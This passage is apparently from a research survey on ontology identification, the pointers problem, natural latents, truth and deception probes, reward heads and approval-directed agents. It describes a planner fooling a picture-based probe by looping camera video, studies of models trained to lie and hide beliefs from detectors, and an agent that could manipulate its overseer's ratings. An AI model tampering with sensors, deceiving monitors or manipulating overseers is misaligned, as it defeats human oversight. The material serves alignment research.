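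The entry makes the same point about chimpanzees, where it may seem more important than it does for diamonds. Someone who values persons, and has only thought of whole human minds as persons, may learn that minds consist of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Even if all the facts about chimpanzee brains are known, any definition of "person" in terms of those parts still implies an answer to how much chimpanzees matter.

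A partial solution is to rebind only the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and leave the others for the programmers. In the discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, people disagree about whether this makes sense. One side argues that a safety guarantee needs a true boundary between diamond and non-diamond, since otherwise there is nothing for the system to get right. The other replies that the true function can have gaps, and that no one has to say whether a diamond survives being taken apart into molecules and put back together. The second view seems better for carbon-14, which the old definition doesn't cover, but it means the planner must avoid outcomes in the gaps or wait for an answer about them.

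### Values stated in a person's terms

So far, the old utility function belonged to an earlier model of the agent's. It could instead belong to a person. Let w be a history of the world as the planner's model describes it, and let U_H be the person's utility function over histories as the person would describe them. If φ turns each w into a probability distribution over the person's histories, the planner can use

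U_AI(w) = E[U_H(φ(w))]

This is de Blanc's construction with whole histories in place of single states. *REPL's and ELK* uses a similar one with a learned map. Suppose w is a history in which someone grinds the vault's diamond to powder and presses it back into a stone. If φ assigns probability 0.6 to "the diamond is there" and 0.4 to "the diamond is gone", the history is worth 0.6. The planner then averages these values over the histories that a plan might lead to, as usual.

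The formula carries over only the values the person already has. Since it averages old utilities, nothing in the new model can score higher than the best outcome in the old one. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) argues that changing a person's ontology generally changes their values too. For example, a person can't give priority to civil rights without believing that they exist, or want to explore other planets before learning that there are any.

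Some systems avoid φ by assuming that the person already thinks in the planner's terms. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, usually makes this assumption. Suppose the owner looks at the looped picture, sees a diamond and goes home. In the planner's model the diamond is gone, so the owner appears content with an empty vault. The system can correct this only by modelling the owner's false belief, so it still has to model the owner's ontology.

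Planning requires a more accurate φ than describing the world does. For description, it would be enough for φ to be right on almost all ordinary histories. But a planner searches for histories with high scores, and a terrible history that φ wrongly maps to a wonderful one gets a very high score. φ therefore has to be right on nearly every history the planner can reach, including strange ones that would never occur unless someone was searching for them.

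A small calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose φ misjudges each bad plan as excellent with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such error among n plans is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Plans searched | Probability of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10 |

The harm depends on how many plans are excellent. If a search of 10,000 plans includes ten excellent ones, about ten bad ones will look just as good, and the planner will choose a bad plan about half the time. Keeping the probability of any error below 1% in a search of that size would require an error rate of about one in a million. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors are more likely to cluster. If φ goes wrong only on plans that tamper with the camera, a search that never considers tampering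 will be safe, but one that keeps improving its best plan so far may move toward tampering.

Diamonds are also easier to map than many things people value. Most people care about their autonomy, for instance, but the concept of autonomy doesn't help predict sensor readings, so a planner's model may contain nothing close to it. φ would still have to identify every history in which people had lost their autonomy, including those in which the planner had subtly manipulated them.

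### Variables that may refer to nothing

The formula assumes that each thing the person values has a counterpart in the planner's model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, questions this assumption. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility and knows the world through a causal model in which most variables are hidden. The things people value, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are hidden variables that they infer from light and sound.

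People also value the things themselves, not just their own estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out. People can also value things they have never thought about. They can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it, because comparing two options only requires working out what differs between them. If none of their choices affects the stranger, we can't infer from their behaviour how much the stranger matters to them.

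Wentworth gives an example of what goes wrong if a system learns only from people's estimates. The system shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may therefore learn that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

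The things a person is estimating may not exist, so trying to learn what they are may not solve the problem. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A planner that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model has no variable for the ghosts' happiness. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

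φ could map every history to "there are no ghosts". The ghosts would then add the same amount to every plan's score, so they wouldn't affect any comparison between plans, as with k for the diamond maximiser. This is harmless if the person only lit some incense for them. But if the person's reasons for being honest and looking after their family all involve the ghosts of their ancestors, dropping the ghosts could discard most of what the person cares about.

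Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, treats such "warrantless goals" separately from changes in a model's level of detail. He gives the example of a system told to find his sister when he doesn't have one. The separation is useful because a nucleus with six protons can correspond to the old model's carbon atom, but nothing corresponds to the sister.

More ordinary cases, such as depression, fall in between. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A planner with a detailed model of the symptoms might have no variable for depression. It could still help people with depression, and we wouldn't want it to just convince them that they were cured.

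Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching models from outside, because the person has their own preferences about how to handle a mismatch. In the idealised case, the system should use the person's starting beliefs along with their utility function. If the person would trust a better model after seeing the evidence for it, a system that reasons from their beliefs will trust it too. If a system becomes convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that conclusion, its plans will be unacceptable to them even if it has their utility function exactly right.

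Real people's beliefs are too muddled to use directly, so Demski would have the system learn how people think they ought to revise their beliefs and concepts, which may differ from how they actually revise them. People have plenty of experience with such revision, since they often discover that something they valued isn't real or isn't what they thought.

The vault example supports Demski's view. De Blanc's criterion selected the swapped translation because it made the models agree, whereas the owner would say they had been wrong about how often looping keeps the diamond safe. The carbon-14 example also supports his view, because the structure of the two models doesn't determine the answer. But his proposal is difficult to carry out, because the system has to learn a person's standards for revising concepts from limited evidence and then apply them to discoveries the person may not understand.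 A mistake in those standards would affect every translation that depends on them.

Wentworth accepts much of this but still thinks a general method for matching models probably exists. He would let the method report failure when a variable such as the ghosts' happiness has no counterpart, as long as it never returned a wrong match. He agrees that someone would then have to decide what to do about the failures, and that this requires Demski's kind of answer.

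### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth's optimism comes from examples like trees. Looking at one tree tells you something about the next, so it is useful for any good predictor to represent what trees have in common. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem about when one model's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable Λ has to account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. They call this mediation:

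P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to work it out. In the exact case, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain. In the approximate case, both entropies have to be small. A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is at least approximately a natural latent. You can find it by measuring any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion barely helps you predict those in a distant portion.

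By the theorem, Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Anything that each observation reveals on its own is information the two share, and all shared information has to pass through Bob's variable, so his variable must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's can be a function of each only if she could work it out from either observation alone.

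Wentworth and Lorell also give a numerical example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. One model might represent the coin's exact bias, while another represents only whether most of the first batch came up heads. That majority can nearly always be inferred from the second batch too, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

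In the vault, suppose X₁ is the camera picture and X₂ is the reading of a scale under the pedestal. While both are accurate, either one reveals whether the diamond is there, so any model whose hidden variable explains why they agree must contain the diamond in some form. If a plan loops the video, the picture shows a diamond whether or not one is there. Seeing the picture then leaves the uncertainty about the diamond at 0.72 bits, the same as without it. Redundancy fails and the guarantee no longer applies, which makes the theorem least helpful for the plans that most need a reliable translation. A later inspection of the vault could replace the camera as the second observation and restore the guarantee, unless the plan also interferes with the inspection.

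The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. Someone still has to find the function and work out which words refer to which natural latents. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do little damage, but the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already pointed out that mixing a tiny amount of another distribution into one agent's predictions can undermine the match. A better model makes different predictions almost by definition, so the result applies most directly to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

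Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, has a similar aim. It concerns how to divide a description of some data into parts so that answering each question about the data requires only the relevant parts. According to *Elementary condensation*, any two agents who do this well enough will arrive at the same concepts. *Condensation and relevance* points out that, as with natural latents, the agents must first agree on some observable variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and that the conclusion needs further assumptions.

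*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a system can recover hidden concepts from labelled classes of data if the classes differ from one another in enough ways. If this holds for only some concepts, the paper still gives guarantees for those. None of this work deals with concepts such as autonomy or personhood, which people may use because of their values as much as to make predictions.

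### Restricting models to readable forms

Designers could also make translation easier by limiting which models the system may learn. Arbital extends the idea of requiring causal models to models written in a rich language, where the best explanation of the sensor readings would already include diamond as, say, category 803,844. Designers would know where such models list their categories, so they could search for diamond again whenever the model changed. The entry proposes starting with a small causal model and a goal about the cause of the cause of a sensor reading.

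This would solve the problem of unfamiliar formats but not of unfamiliar concepts. Category 803,844 might include carbon-14, or the model might have several overlapping categories where people have one. The permitted models may also predict worse than an ordinary neural network, which would give developers a reason to use the network instead. A language flexible enough to match the network would bring back the problem of models that simulate other programs.

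Recent attempts to learn models of this general kind are at an early stage. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) has a system explain each change it sees as a short program assembled from reusable steps, then tests it on longer programs than any in its training. *BabyTheorist* (2026) is a benchmark for the same ability, and none of the methods in its main comparison got past the second level. Those methods included two open language models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 27B, so the result doesn't show what the strongest systems could do. The steps in these programs are learned internal codes, so a person can see that the model applied one step after another without knowing what any of them means.

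It may be easier to leave the network as it is and extract a simpler model afterwards. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic do this by training a system to describe a language model's internal states in words. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead presents a method for finding a small causal model inside a network without an expert proposing one first. Under certain assumptions, the method provably recovers the underlying factors up to a simple change of scale or form. In one experiment, a recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers had in mind. For two other concepts, agreement on a different measure was 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for the controls.

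The guarantee depends on knowing how many factors there are, which nobody knows for a model of the physical world. The researchers also have not yet tested whether changing the factors reliably changes what a network does on complex tasks. As with the probes for ellipses, they could recognise the factor behind the 0.80 only because they already had values of the concept to compare it with.

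## Finding the valued quantity with labelled examples

Someone who knows the valued quantity in some situations can use those situations as labelled examples to build a planner's score, without finding out which internal values represent the quantity. The vault's designer would stage some runs with the diamond in place and others with it removed, record the predictor's internal states in each, and fit a probe that turns a state into the probability that the diamond is there. If the probe does well on harder runs whose outcome can still be checked, the designer would use its output as the planner's score.

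Most probes are linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this one:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · (h − μ))

The state h is a list of numbers, μ is the average state over the training examples, and y is the label, such as 1 for "diamond there". The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h − μ, with weights w, and turns it into a probability using the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

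### A probe that reads the picture

Suppose the vault predictor's state contains two relevant values. The first is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and −1 when it is gone. The second is 3 when the picture shows a diamond and −3 when it doesn't. While the camera is accurate, only the states (1, 3) and (−1, −3) occur, and with equal numbers of each, their average is (0, 0).

Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 4 give the same outputs on these two states, 0.98 and 0.02. The weights (4, 0) use only the diamond's value, while (0, 1.33) use only the picture's. All of these weights fit the labels equally well, so the penalty determines which are chosen. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.4, 1.2), which give a probe that relies mostly on the picture because the picture's values are larger.

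| Situation | State | Output with weights (0.4, 1.2) | Output with weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond there, camera accurate | (1, 3) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| diamond gone, camera accurate | (−1, −3) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| diamond there, video looped | (1, 3) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| diamond gone, video looped | (−1, 3) | 0.96 | 0.02 |

With the trained probe, guarding scores 0.69 and looping scores 0.97, so the planner chooses looping. With the probe that reads only the diamond, guarding still scores 0.69 but looping scores 0.21. The planner loops even though the predictor represents the diamond perfectly and the trained probe passed every test with an accurate camera.

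The designer can fix this by adding labelled runs in which the video is looped. The last two situations differ only in the first value, so training has to shift weight onto that value. The designer must still know where the diamond was during those runs, and the added labels don't help with tricks that nobody staged or with a predictor that represents the two looped states as one.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this failure in real language models. Each prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested, then fitted a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only, where the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same.

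The results use AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. At the network's last layer, the probe scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same internal states, so those states still contained the bit. However, the mixed probe also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may also have read it from a retained copy of the prompt.

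Ambiguous labels can still lead to the right quantity. Two other models in the same study gave rivals a constant answer, and the probes fitted to their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. A designer with only the ally trials can't tell whether a probe has learned the right quantity.

### Reward heads

Model-based reinforcement learning uses this approach routinely. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to act inside its own world model. One network compresses video frames into lists of numbers, and another predicts how those lists change with each action. The researchers then add a reward head, a small network that reads the world model's internal output h_t at time t and predicts the rewards recorded in the data at that moment and over the next eight steps. Training minimises

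−Σₙ ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t), for n from 0 to 8

which is small when the head gave a high probability to the rewards that followed.

After that, the world model generates imagined sequences, the reward head scores each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total score. A separate value head estimates the reward that would come after an imagined sequence ends. The agent learned from recorded gameplay alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

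The reward head is a utility function over internal states that developers fit to recorded rewards instead of writing it by hand. When the model changes, they can refit the head to the same rewards, so they don't have to translate a formula. Hafner and his co-authors normally freeze the world model while the policy trains. If they let it keep changing, they have to keep applying the reward loss so that the head still works.

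A designer who refits a probe after every update and checks it only on familiar cases could switch to a different quantity without noticing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of its instructions without changing its weights. A probe fitted under one version and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other fourteen. Probes refitted for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000. In the worst case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

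A reward head can also affect what the world model represents, since its training signal may pass back into the model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the previous version of Dreamer, tested the size of this effect by blocking either the signals from predicting reward and value or the signals from reconstructing the input. Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction, which should make its states more useful for a new goal than MuZero's.

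Another difficulty is that the head trains on states the model computed from real observations but has to score imagined states. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) addresses this with an extra training step. The model starts from a recorded moment and runs forward along the recorded actions without new observations, and the head learns to predict the recorded rewards. Only the head changes during this step. This training helps the head score imagined states along recorded actions, but a policy may try actions for which there is no recorded reward.

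In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a robot practises in imagination, and its reward comes from a classifier that reads the world model's internal states and predicts whether the task is complete. An imagined run ends once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, partly so that the robot can't keep collecting reward for a finished task. The researchers didn't train a reward model for a second world model because they judged it too inaccurate for optimising a policy.

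The labels are dependable in Minecraft, because the game keeps track of what the player has obtained, but the vault has no such record.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. They wanted to find what a language model represents as true, including in cases where people can't check the answer. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no". A probe read the internal states for both and produced two probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised the average of

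(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average state of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's state, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe wouldn't just detect the last word.

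Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%.

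Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the formula. The hope had been that few properties besides truth would. Let b be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = b and p⁻ = 1 − b. The first term is then (b − b)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This holds whether b records the true answer or the presence of the letter k in the question.

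The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They had a language model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it represents.

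Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, again used labels, but only from easy cases. They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model with Bob in its prompt accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

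They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between a probe trained to give Bob's answers and one trained to give the right answers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. The method from Burns and colleagues, trained without labels on all the examples, recovered 15% on Bob's hard questions.

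Alice's labels were as ambiguous as the ally trials, since they fit both the truth and whatever the model was about to answer. The probes usually followed the truth in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. Jayabahu's probes similarly were perfect on rival trials at an earlier layer but reversed near the end of the network. Probes on very early layers can also fail. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on ones containing "not". By the middle layers, they did well on both kinds.

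### How far probes generalise

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

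A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So the model contains a direction that works in general, but training on one kind of example doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer almost exactly (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new kind of example. A designer could use this comparison to explain a failure afterwards but not to anticipate it, because training the second probe requires labels the designer doesn't have.

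Telling a model to lie may be an unreliable way to get examples of lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to separate answers given under honest instructions from answers given under instructions to lie. In 29–41% of the supposed lies, the model had answered correctly anyway. The probes separated these from the honest answers as well as they separated the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on both. The probes may have been detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar allows, but a probe that detected only the instruction would have given the same result.

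These probes also depended heavily on style. When the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote like a pirate or in slang, detection fell to chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles. Broader training data also helped Ying and colleagues, though in both cases the researchers knew which variations to add.

Wording can mislead a probe even about what a model knows. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases from the Liars' Bench benchmark in which a model denies knowing an answer that it does know. The benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials and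 most of the honest answers weren't.

To remove this clue, the researchers compared lies and honest denials that used the same sentence. They also built a new probe from 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denials. The probe separated the lies from the identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Across the benchmark, with thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half the lies in any model.

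A good AUROC shows only that a probe ranks examples correctly, so the choice of threshold still matters. At a middle layer, a probe trained like the benchmark's own ranked the false denials well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's usual threshold. The scale of a probe's output also matters for a planner, which averages that output over possible outcomes. Bad scaling can change which plan has the highest average.

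The least encouraging results come from models trained, rather than prompted, to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined earlier models of this kind in *Did you lie?* and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so the labels in earlier tests may have been wrong. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 new models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is female would use feminine word endings when translating into French but claim not to know the user's gender.

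The team tested three detectors that use internal states or the probabilities of the model's next words. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning, which favours this method.

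The vault's owner would face the same kind of shift. The staged runs resemble prompted lies, but the plans that a search finds are unlike anything in the training data. A few errors may be acceptable in a tool that flags answers for someone to check, but a planner's search tends to find the plans where those errors occur.

### Rewards from a language model's internal states

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire, in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the reward for training a language model to make fewer false claims. They started with Gemma-3-12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web searches. The team used the resulting labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim is false.

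When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain it, retract it or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for high grades. The reward also depends on whether the original model judges the response readable and on topic.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer mistakes before any repairs. Another 13 came from repairing flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Adding the same probes and inserted repairs to the original model, without reward training, reduced false claims by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit comes from monitoring. The probes missed many false claims, and Gemini supplied both the training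 labels and the final evaluation.

The experiment directly compared reading a model's states with asking the model. Prasad and colleagues generated up to 256 possible repairs for each false claim and chose the best, either by the probes' grades or by asking Gemma to rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. With 256 repairs, choosing by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts. They were also cheap. Computing for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini grade the repairs would have cost an estimated $344,000.

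Training a model against a detector of its internal states can make the detector stop detecting what it was meant to detect. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and the repairs, as graded by Gemini, kept improving over 360 training steps. The researchers say this might change with more training.

### Inferring a person's utility function

All these methods need someone to supply the labels. *Finding Goals in the World Model* instead proposes inferring a person's utility function from how the world model represents that person. The proposal came from a 2022 research programme in which Wentworth was the mentor. The utility function would take sequences of the model's internal states as input, and a separate planner would search for actions that score well on it.

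The first step is to train a world model purely to predict observations. One program then looks inside it for the person, whom the proposal calls the operator, and estimates their policy. Another program asks which utility functions would make that policy look both simple in its aims and competent. In simplified form, a utility function U has probability

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does better than the operator's by U)

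K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. If few random policies would do better than the operator, the denominator is small and U becomes more likely.

Suppose the vault's owner is the operator, and 1 random policy in 1,000 would do better than the owner at keeping the diamond safe, while 1 in 10 would do better at keeping a diamond in the picture. If "the diamond is safe" takes 5 more bits to write than "a diamond is in the picture", its relative weight is 1,000/2⁵, or about 31, against 10 for the picture. If these are the only two candidates, its probability is 0.76. If it takes 8 more bits, its weight is 1,000/2⁸, or about 3.9, and its probability drops to 0.28, although the owner's behaviour is the same.

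The length of U depends on the model's ontology, because U must be written in terms of the model's internal states. If the model represents pictures simply and diamonds in a roundabout way, the formula will favour the picture. The proposal lists this as a weakness, along with the risk that the program will mistake a chess computer or a thermostat-like device for a highly competent agent with simple goals.

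The proposal also relies heavily on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The program must find the part of the world model that represents the operator and replace it with other policies to see what would happen. According to the proposal, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations inside a neural network's world model. The group implemented only a tiny example with short lists of possible policies, environments and utility functions.

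Wentworth's own suggestion, "retarget the search", instead assumes that a trained system has learned a general search procedure that can accept different goals and an internal concept close to what people value. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then make the concept the goal of the search. *Finding Goals in the World Model* has programmers write the search procedure themselves, so researchers don't have to find it and its goal is easy to replace. It then uses a mathematical definition of agents and goals to identify what the person values, rather than looking for an existing concept as Wentworth would.

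A commenter on the proposal wondered why researchers with such good tools would need the mathematics, since they could show the system footage of the operator, see which representation of preferences becomes active, and use that. This method would again use labelled examples, with "the operator is on screen" as the label, and the designer would again have to check whether the representation tracked the operator's preferences or something else in the footage.

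## Asking the model instead of reading its states

A designer who uses a formula or a probe has to work with the model's internal states. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a design that avoids this. The planner asks a question about each possible action, in terms a person would understand, and uses the answer as the action's score.

His question is about a person's verdict. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is the overseer's rating of action a, from 0 to 1, the agent chooses

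a* = argmax_a E[R(a)]

where argmax picks out the action that makes the expected rating largest. Christiano calls this agent approval-directed, as opposed to goal-directed. The ratings are hypothetical, so the overseer doesn't have to spend hours on every decision and can oversee many agents at once.

### Three kinds of answering system

Christiano treats the part that answers the question as a black box and considers three versions of it.

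In the easiest case, the system can give a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The planner describes an overseer who understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and must rate action a from 0 to 1, then asks the system how likely each rating is. If the system gives 0.5 and 0.9 a 50% chance each, the expected rating is 0.7. The planner repeats this for every action. The designer can get a wiser overseer's ratings just by describing a wiser overseer in the question.

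At the opposite extreme, the system handles only precise mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The designer can't mention an owner or a diamond, and has to define the overseer's considered judgment as a computation. Christiano has written such definitions but is hesitant about them because they involve a very long process of reflection, during which a person might come to care less about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. This is much less likely to happen to someone who spends a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Christiano expects real systems to fall between these two cases, sharing some but not all of our concepts.

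He considers a third case even harder, in which the system learns only from examples, so the overseer must define approval through ratings. At each step T, the agent predicts approval_T(a) for every available action a, takes the action with the highest prediction, and records its next observation. The overseer can enter a rating for any action at any time, and the agent updates its predictions. A clever enough agent would work out that approval_T(a) means whatever rating the overseer will later enter.

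An action could then score well because the overseer approves of it, or because it changes what the overseer enters. Christiano wanted the agent to respond only to the approval. But he acknowledged that the agent's predictions depend on what it expects to do, which affects what the overseer does later. One reader imagined an argument so persuasive that anyone who read it would adopt alien values and approve of the agent, and thought the agent would choose to present it. Someone other than the overseer might also enter false ratings. Christiano thought the method was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. He later concluded that it was the closest of the three to how developers train neural networks.

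### Why a question is easier to set up

In the vault example, swapping the labels of the two looped states doesn't change the honest answers to "Is the diamond still there?", which stay at 0.7 for guarding and 0.2 for looping. The answering system has to undo the swap, so the designer doesn't need to. The same question also works after engineers replace the model, whereas utility rebinding would require someone to redefine carbon when the model starts to represent nuclei.

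The answering system computes its answer from internal states, so its output is a function of those states, like a utility function or a probe. The way it learned that function matters. If designers train it only on runs with an accurate camera, it has the same ambiguity as the probe in the previous section. A language model has also learned the word "diamond" from a lot of text, some of it about thefts and doctored footage. That gives it more evidence about what the word means when the picture doesn't match what happened to the diamond, but doesn't guarantee that it will use the word correctly about a vault it has never encountered.

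People can also check answers one case at a time. The owner can ask about runs whose outcome they know, then follow up with "Is the video live?" or "Where are the guards?" If the system answers confidently that the diamond is safe but also that the video is a recording, the owner has a reason to investigate. The owner can't question a number computed from unlabelled states in this way.

Christiano gave a small example from his own programming. He needed a function to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, and wrote a simple rule that performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice, without having to describe what made one method better. The model could have prompted him for more labels when its predictions were uncertain.

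But asking a question can't recover information the model doesn't have. If the vault's model has merged the looped states, an answer computed from its state alone must be the same whether or not the guards stay on duty. A system that also takes the plan as input might account for the guards, but it must have learned to do so from something other than the merged model.

### Predictions or representations

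Two people discussing a design for value learning disagreed about whether translation between ontologies was the right problem to work on. The design would infer a person's ontology and utility function from their behaviour. It could then use them in three ways:

- It could imitate the person.
- It could search for plans that the person's own model predicts will turn out well.
- It could translate the person's utility function into the planner's ontology, using a map like φ from the section on carrying over utility functions.

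Searching with the person's model is close to approval direction. The system could solve a logic puzzle that the person can't, because the person would recognise the solution. But if the person's model predicts that nanotechnology does nothing, the person will expect a plan that uses it to do nothing. Translation would let the system use its own better predictions, but the designer was pessimistic about finding a reliable enough φ.

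The critic replied that the system would use its representation of the person's values only to predict what the person would prefer in unfamiliar situations, such as those an AI's plans might create. The critic therefore saw the problem as how well predictions learned in familiar situations carry over to new ones, and thought it would be clearer to study that.

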